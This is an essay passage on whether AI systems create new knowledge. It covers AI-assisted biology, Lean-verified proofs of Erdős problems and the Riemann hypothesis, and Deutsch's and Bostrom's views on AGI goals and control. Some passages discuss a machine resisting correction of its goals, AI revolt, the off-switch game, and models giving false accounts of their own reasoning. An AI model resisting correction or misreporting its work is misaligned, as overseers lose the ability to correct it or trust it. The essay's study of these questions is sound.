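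Laboratory results provide a better check. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had an unpublished answer to the question of how certain pieces of DNA that travel inside viruses spread between species of bacteria. When they asked the co-scientist, its top-ranked hypothesis was also that the DNA's protein shells pick up tails from different viruses. *New Scientist* then reported that Penadés's group had published a key part of the answer in 2023, and Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already appeared in print separately. At Stanford, Gary Peltz tested drugs that the system had suggested against liver fibrosis, and some of them reduced it in laboratory-grown tissue. Another fibrosis researcher objected that scientists already knew these drugs had this effect. In both cases the co-scientist made sensible connections between published findings. Such connections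 are useful, and people often make discoveries this way, but neither case is good evidence that the system created a new explanation.

POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues also released in February 2025, leaves the conjecturing to others and automates the tests. Given a hypothesis, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune response, one agent derives a measurable consequence and designs a statistical test of it. Another agent carries out the test on existing data. The result is a p-value, the probability of data at least this striking if there were no real effect. The system turns each p-value into a number e, for example by

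e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies these numbers together. If two tests give p-values of 0.04 and 0.01, the values of e are 2.5 and 5, and their product is 12.5. With a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the system accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10. This works because e averages at most 1 when there is no effect, whatever happened in the earlier tests. The running product then has at most one chance in ten of ever reaching 10.

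In a comparison by Huang's team, POPPER did about as well as human experts in a tenth of the time. But the guarantee holds only if each consequence really bears on the hypothesis, and a language model judges whether it does.

Popper would also have objected to the use of his name. Each successful test raises a running total until it counts as enough proof of the hypothesis. A failed test, say with p = 0.64, multiplies the total by 0.625 but never refutes the hypothesis. The system refutes only the assumption that there is no effect, and it treats this as growing support for the hypothesis, which Popper said evidence could never provide.

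### Open problems from Paul Erdős

Mathematicians can check a proof much more strictly than biologists can check a hypothesis. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and many are now stated exactly in Lean, so a program can try to solve them without a person to judge its answers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a successor to AlphaEvolve in that it uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several language-model agents. According to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), it solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean, later solved the same nine, but the hardest ones cost more. Variation and selection therefore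 saved money, but a language model and a strict checker were enough to solve these problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of these. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, adds that many of those solved by AI had been obscure and were solved with slight changes to familiar techniques.

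He therefore chose 68 statements still open in August 2026 that seemed to him the most interesting and difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI turned them into a test. Each model gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each statement in Lean without human help. The test addresses Tao's complaint that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the costs or how much people helped.

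Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
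| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. On most of the other problems, the model made two to five attempts and failed every time. The scores may understate its ability, because it can find an argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single release by OpenAI that month. These were new results, because there were no existing proofs for a model to have memorised. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it is still unclear how original they were, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and experts can take a long time to tell whether it was.

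### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. OpenAI says most results came from one fixed procedure and on average took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service.

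OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

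Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises readers to treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

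A Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code and the written paper did not contain the same proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The mismatch matters for explanation because people read the paper to understand why the result is true, but the computer checked a different proof. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had earlier found a smaller mismatch of this kind, in which the model described a method of addition that it had not used.

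People have also disputed whose ideas these are. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier release in August, says that the company's staff helped write up and formalise the results but that the mathematical arguments were the AI's. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians think two of the ten results reused recent ideas without proper citation.

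A more controlled test suggests that the ability is real. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in proofs of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system, built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36, though the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten answers.

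### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has the real part ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, volunteers confirmed in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves exactly the statement that experts had earlier written into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that several independent proof checkers accept it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo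 repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge says that he worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note: "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge is an Anthropic employee describing his company's product, and he has not said in detail which ideas were his and which were Claude's.

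He admits he does not yet understand all the arguments. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and wanted a proof mainly to learn why it is true. Tao had said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either.

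Mathematicians are therefore in a similar position to engineers who open Deutsch's oracle and have to guess what its program means. The mathematicians' task is easier, since every step is recorded and follows from earlier ones. If experts still could not understand the argument after many years, that would count against Deutsch's claim about human minds, but a few days or months of confusion do not.

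### Research without an automatic check

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents on work that can't be checked in Lean. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave much the same result.

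Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than the one that wrote OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Still, being able to write code, run experiments and correct their own programming errors was not enough for these agents. They also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and whether the answer was worth reporting, whereas in AlphaEvolve's problems somebody has already decided what a good result looks like.

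### What people supplied

All these results can be interpreted to mean either that a predictor combined with criticism already creates new knowledge, or that people did the creative part because they supplied the problem, the evaluator and the standard of success.

AlphaEvolve and Explanatory Learning fit the second reading well. People wrote the language of Odeen's rules, and they worked for months on what AlphaEvolve should reward. The 2026 proofs are harder to explain this way. Riemann posed his problem in 1859, and the standards of proof are older, but we would still credit a person who proved his hypothesis with creating something. Lean can check whether a step follows, but it gives little help in finding a step to try. Anyone writing a long proof has to guess intermediate results that nobody has stated before, then find out whether they are true. If Claude did much of this for the Riemann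 hypothesis, as Alpöge says, it was making conjectures and testing them.

Models have found some proofs without relying on an outside checker such as Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance problem, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Epoch AI notes that a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument depends on a deep result missing from Lean's library. The model must therefore have found or avoided errors largely without Lean.

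These proofs also weaken the argument in "Creative Blocks" that a programmer cannot specify an acceptable new explanation without already having it. In mathematics, a programmer can specify one in advance by accepting any text that Lean verifies as a proof of the statement. The harder part was finding good candidates in a reasonable time, which language models can now do for some famous problems.

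But such specifications are rare outside mathematics and programming. Nobody can write a program that accepts all and only the good explanations of dark matter. The evidence is much weaker where people have had to judge the ideas themselves. The co-scientist's best-known success combined already published findings, and the experts in Kirgis's study rejected both papers. These cases count against the first reading as a claim about knowledge in general, but the trials were few, and developers have since improved on the models tested.

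Deutsch could also reply that proving a given statement is different from explaining something. Whether that reply works for the Riemann hypothesis depends on what the 17 million lines contain. If they are just a long calculation, with no idea that applies anywhere else, he can say that the machine found a proof and people still have to do the explaining. But if mathematicians extract a new concept from them and use it to solve other problems, the proof has reach, and it would be hard to deny that Claude at least helped create an explanation.

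Humans may not have chosen all the problems either. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself came up with some of the questions that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts answer, because some were very specific and others went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, somebody at OpenAI had presumably told the model to look for problems in mathematics.

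## Goals, disobedience and tests for general intelligence

Deutsch holds that choosing a problem is part of thinking, so a program that can only pursue goals somebody else has fixed is not a general intelligence, however well it pursues them. In the 2019 essay, he uses chess as his example. Ever since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess programs by narrowing the search further and further to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but halfway through a game it could decide to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program cannot consider these options, because its programmers made it good at chess by excluding them.

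People looking for an explanation often change their minds about which problem is worth solving and what would count as solving it. Deutsch concludes that objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinker guesses, criticises and replaces during the search. Popper had already said this about aims and standards.

### Uranium in 1900

In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch asked Pinker to imagine asking someone in 1900 what knowledge people would need to generate as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom, although physicists had just discovered radioactivity. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch says any other limit on the machine's thoughts would cause the same problem, because sooner or later it would need an idea from outside the limit.

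Deutsch then extends the argument from ideas to goals. He says the machine would have had to choose whether to work on steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. It would have needed values to make that choice and the ability to change them, or it would have got stuck once it had tried everything its original values allowed.

### Pinker's reply and Bostrom's thesis

Pinker accepted that the machine would need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. He uses "goal" to mean a state that a system works to bring about, as a thermostat does. Like Hume, he thinks that a system's goals are independent of its ability to work out how to achieve them. A machine could therefore look for a new melody or a new cure without wanting to walk around, unless somebody had programmed that drive into it, and it might be content to serve people forever. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't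 call such a machine general, because a creative system cannot also be obedient.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly separated intelligence from goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a subgoal is something it wants as a means to another goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips.

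Bostrom and Pinker draw opposite lessons from this. Pinker calls the paperclip scenario preposterous and expects engineers to build safety into AI, as they build brakes into cars. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some subgoals, such as gaining resources, staying in operation and keeping their final goals unchanged. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would resist a programmer who tried to change that goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

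Part of the disagreement with Deutsch is about definitions. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that could never question its goal of making paperclips might therefore be superintelligent in his sense without being an AGI in Deutsch's, and it would be just as dangerous whichever definition we used.

They also disagree about whether such a machine could cope with new problems as well as people can. Deutsch thinks that forcing a mind to direct all its creativity toward one goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the near absence of progress in prehistory, which he attributes to cultures that trained children to dread anything new. But if he is right about those cultures, they suppressed new methods as well as new goals, so they are weak evidence about a machine that has one fixed goal but is free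 to choose any method.

Creative people have also obeyed orders. Around 1940, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues designed a successful bomber while imprisoned by the Soviet secret police. Deutsch can reply that Tupolev was still able to disobey, and that he paid attention to threats because he was a person with aims of his own. That is a good reply, but it limits the claim to saying that a creative mind must be able to disobey, even if it may obey for a long time.

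### Whether final goals must be open to revision

A machine in 1900 with the fixed final goal of generating electricity could have considered using steam, sunlight or uranium, and revised its estimate of which subgoal was most promising. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is a more general example. It gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, while its final goal of maximising reward never changes. AIXI cannot actually be run, but it shows that a fixed final goal need not put any computable idea out of reach. The uranium example therefore shows only that subgoals must be open to revision.

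A better argument for Deutsch's conclusion starts from the fact that people state goals in terms of theories. Suppose that in 1750 somebody had built a machine to store as much as possible of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning materials gave off. If the machine was any good at explaining, it would have discovered, as Antoine Lavoisier did a few decades later, that there is no phlogiston. It would then have had to decide whether to stop, collect fuel or do something else, and its original goal would not have determined which.

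Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper, and proposed a mathematical method for translating a goal from an old theory into a new one. A defender of Bostrom can say that a fixed translation rule would be enough, but somebody would have to choose the rule without knowing what the new theory will be, which is Deutsch's point about uranium again. Engineers could avoid theories by defining the goal as a high reading on some meter, but then the machine could achieve its goal by tampering with the meter. So there are serious reasons to think that a mind which keeps replacing its theories must sometimes reinterpret its final goals too, though the argument doesn't guarantee that people would like the new interpretation.

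Deutsch also told Pinker that goals are a matter of morality. He thinks people can find errors in moral ideas by criticism, as they do in scientific ones, so an AGI could realize that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet. Followers of Hume reply that someone can understand a moral argument and not care. Deutsch could say that whatever makes a mind care is also part of its program and therefore open to change, but this is a conjecture, and there is no AGI yet to examine.

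Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021) raises a different difficulty, that people might enslave AIs no more than nature has enslaved people to drives such as sex and status. Deutsch counts people as universal explainers despite these drives, so inborn drives cannot rule out general intelligence. He can answer that people are able to overrule their drives, as celibate monks and hunger strikers do. In the Oxford Martin School's version of his 2012 essay, he writes that only the brain can understand that obeying an inborn instinct can be morally wrong.

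This answer should worry engineers who hope to control an AGI by giving it suitable drives. Natural selection favoured the sex drive because it led to children, but people who understood the connection invented contraception.

### Programs as persons

Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is what makes someone a person, so he counts any program with that ability as a person. He considers it racist to deny this because the program runs on silicon. In his view, taking away a running AGI's computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment, and making the AGI work for others would be slavery. He argues that "programming" a running AGI would be educating it, and he compares creating an AGI to raising a child.

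In the essay, Deutsch also leaves open, among other questions, whether two copies of an AGI still executing identical steps are one person or two, and whether a billion copies would have a billion votes. He returned to copying in an interview, Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), where he said that an AGI would have to own its computer, since otherwise it would be a slave without even a body of its own. If it copied itself onto the same computer, each copy would have half the memory and processing time. A copy elsewhere would need another computer, which somebody would have to buy. Deutsch therefore doubts that the number of AGIs would explode. He thinks voting rules would need to change, but points out that children and recent immigrants already have human rights without the vote.

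Daniel Dennett objected that nobody could punish an AGI that can restore itself from a backup, so its promises would not be credible. Deutsch replies that a court could fine it, which would reduce its access to computing power. He adds that people don't keep their promises mainly from fear of punishment.

Pinker questions whether an AGI would have any subjective experience, and so whether there would be anyone to hold the rights. An essay in Aeon treats intelligence, consciousness and personhood as separate ways in which a machine might resemble people. If rights depend on being able to suffer, a dog has some even though it can't explain anything, and an AGI might have none even if it could explain everything. Deutsch says that subjective experience comes with general intelligence. His claim depends on the assumption that any program that can create explanations must also have experiences.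 Pinker thinks nobody can ever decide whether that is true.

Pinker and Deutsch agreed that switching off ChatGPT is not murder, but for different reasons. Pinker was unwilling to grant it any inner life, although he thought a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website was "pretty creative". Deutsch denied that it was creative, since even a calculator can produce a number that nobody has seen before.

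### What follows for control

Deutsch told Pinker that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe. His remedy is to give AGIs full rights and raise them as members of a society with what Popper called traditions of criticism, which are stable customs for finding fault with existing ideas. He thinks people already raise children this way very well, and that at most about one in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

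Even that rate would mean about 80 such people in a population of 8 billion, and it may not apply to programs. Children inherit much the same social feelings, which an AGI might lack, and a million copies of one AGI would all start with the same faults. Deutsch himself says in the 2019 essay that, without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. If he is right, nobody could prove beforehand that it will never think of violence.

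Pinker would rather build tools than agents. If Deutsch is right, a tool will eventually get stuck on a problem that requires a new goal, but its users could then supply one, as AlphaEvolve's users did when they rewrote its evaluators. Bostrom thinks the difficulty is to give a machine the right final goal before it is powerful enough to resist correction.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a compromise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which the machine is unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. A person knows which, and will switch the machine off if the action is bad. The machine's expected results are

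act without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

let the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the machine does best by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by letting the person decide. Deutsch could object that the machine's deeper goal, giving people what they want, is fixed, and that people's ideas of what is good need improving. Still, in this example a machine that treats its goals as guesses is easier to control than one that is certain of them, as long as the person knows better than the machine.

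### Why Deutsch rejects behavioural tests

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Deutsch objects that the test requires a judge who can think. According to a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, nobody can automate the test without first knowing how to write an AGI, so programmers could not use it to select among evolving programs. People could act as judges over the internet, but he sees no reason to think a program that fools them for longer is closer to being a person.

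Experiments give this last point some support. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that after five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, a far more capable program that was given no such role.

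Testing for disobedience is no easier. Deutsch imagines a school that teaches disobedience and tests it with an end-of-term exam that gives extra credit for not turning up. A pupil who disobeys in order to pass is doing what the school wants.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that a judge has to explain where the knowledge in a program's replies came from. The same joke could appear on the screen whether the program created it or its programmers thought of it and stored it. If the program created the joke, it can think, but otherwise the humor came from the programmers.

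The philosopher Ned Block had made a similar argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and answers each remark by looking up a suitable reply. It would pass Turing's test, but all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the people who compiled the list. Like the list of the oracle's answers, this one would not fit into the universe, so a real program that passes must be doing something cleverer. Block's example still shows that we cannot tell from good answers alone how a machine produced them.

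### The quantum-gravity test

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to receive an award. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* recounts that Axel Springer's Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

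Altman described a future model, "GPT-8", that works out a theory of quantum gravity, reconciling quantum theory with general relativity. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…*, he added that the model would still look like a language model but could tell the story of how it did this, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose to work on them. He asked Deutsch whether that would convince him. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

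This is consistent with Deutsch's 2019 essay, in which he agrees with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see it, but says that this won't help anyone write the program. Nobody could turn Altman's test into an automatic score for training, because nobody can specify the correct theory in advance. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his view that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and Altman included that choice in his test. A model that worked on quantum gravity because a user told it to would fail this part, even if its theory was right. Most of the mathematical proofs of 2026 would fail it too, because people set the problems.

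Deutsch has also told The Spectator that existing large language models are not the way to achieve AGI. That is consistent with his saying what would change his mind, but his answer is harder to reconcile with the views of followers who rule out AGI from language models. A forum post, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, uses his theory to argue that AGI will not emerge from scaling and won't take anyone by surprise. But if a system that looks like a language model could pass Altman's test, its developers might not know what they had built until it passed.

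Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. Deutsch could reply that a mind able to create such an explanation could learn the rest. But this reply depends on his conjecture that anything that can create some explanations can create them all. If limited explainers are possible, a program that was good only at physics might pass the test.

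Almost every person would fail the test, so failing it would not show that a machine lacks general intelligence. Physicists might also argue for decades about whether a machine's theory of quantum gravity was right, because they expect quantum effects on gravity to become strong only at energies of around 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, about 10¹⁵ times the energy of collisions in the largest particle accelerator. If Deutsch were convinced that the machine had passed, he would have to conclude that OpenAI was selling the labour of a person.

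### True stories and invented ones

A language model has trained on the memoirs of many scientists, so it could write a moving account of its discovery even if the account were false. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did something as simple as adding two numbers. The people judging GPT-8 would therefore need other evidence, and they would have records that Einstein's biographers never had.

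Researchers could read the instructions the model received to see whether somebody had suggested the problem. They could also search its training data for the central idea, and check whether the failed attempts it described appear in its saved working before the final theory. Suppose that, by its account, the model gave up one approach because it detected that energy was not conserved. Researchers could restart it many times from an earlier point, preventing it from detecting this each time. If it gave up the approach just as often, the stated reason was probably not the real one. Editing the text would not be enough to prevent the detection, because the model might represent the problem in its activations without writing it down, and researchers can so far interpret only a fraction of those activations.

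People also invent reasons for what they do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. Their mistaken explanations don't show that they couldn't think, and a false story from GPT-8 would likewise not prove that it had created nothing.

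Deutsch's test requires a true explanation of where the theory came from, but the model does not have to provide it. Historians can explain how Einstein arrived at his theories, and correct him where he misremembered. This makes the test harder to pass by eloquence alone, though applying it requires much better knowledge of how these models work.

### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet proposed a measure that does not depend on anyone's story. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, a task adds to a system's score in proportion to

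generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

where the difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised, the priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and the experience is what it learned from practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task of difficulty 0.6, both starting with priors of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8, their scores are 2 and about 0.67. A program that becomes a champion only after millions of games may therefore be less intelligent than a person who plays fairly well after ten.

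Chollet's tests, called ARC-AGI, began as puzzles with coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system plays small games without instructions. It has to learn how each game works and what counts as winning by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, but the best score by a leading model at the release was 0.5 per cent.

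On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

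The context is the information a model can take into account at one time, and in a long game somebody has to decide what to keep in it. The foundation uses the Standard score to compare models, but the higher score shows what the model can do with better record-keeping. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was an AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Popper's cycle than most tests do, because a player has to guess how a game works, including what its goal is, and test those guesses. But the designer chose the goal, so the player is finding out what someone else wants rather than deciding what is worth doing. A person who quit because the games were dull would score zero, and Deutsch would not consider that person less intelligent for it.

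A high score also does not show that the player has an explanation. Someone can learn that a switch opens a door without knowing why, and in a game there may be no deeper reason to find. The score is hard to interpret by Chollet's own definition, because outsiders don't know how much practice on similar games a model had in training. To test for explanation, a tester could ask the model to state the rules it had found, then change one rule and ask what else would change before letting it play again.

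### The Nature commentary

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, think that AI already has general intelligence. They argued this in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They judge general intelligence by breadth and depth, meaning competence in many fields and more than superficial ability in each. Because no person is perfect or can do every task, they require neither. Their evidence includes GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test and language models' results in olympiads and other expert-level work.

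The commentary also denies that general intelligence requires goals of one's own. It compares language models to the oracle at Delphi, which people could consult but which did not start anything by itself. Deutsch used an oracle to argue almost the opposite. He imagined an alien device that could answer every question about experiments, but people would still have to think of the questions.

Their best argument is that it is unfair to ask a language model for a theory of quantum gravity when people credit strangers with general intelligence after an ordinary conversation. Deutsch can reply that we already have an explanation of the stranger, who learned a language and a culture as a child from limited and confusing evidence. A language model has trained on a large part of everything people have written, including most of their explanations, so the same answer to a physics question may need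 a different explanation when it comes from a model. That difference justifies asking more of the model, but evidence that it has gone beyond its training should still count.

Breadth and depth show that a system can apply existing explanations to many problems, which is more than Deutsch's comparison with a calculator suggests. But they don't show whether it can create an explanation that nobody has given it. Similarly, a student could pass every exam in a university without having a new idea, or have one despite failing most of the exams.
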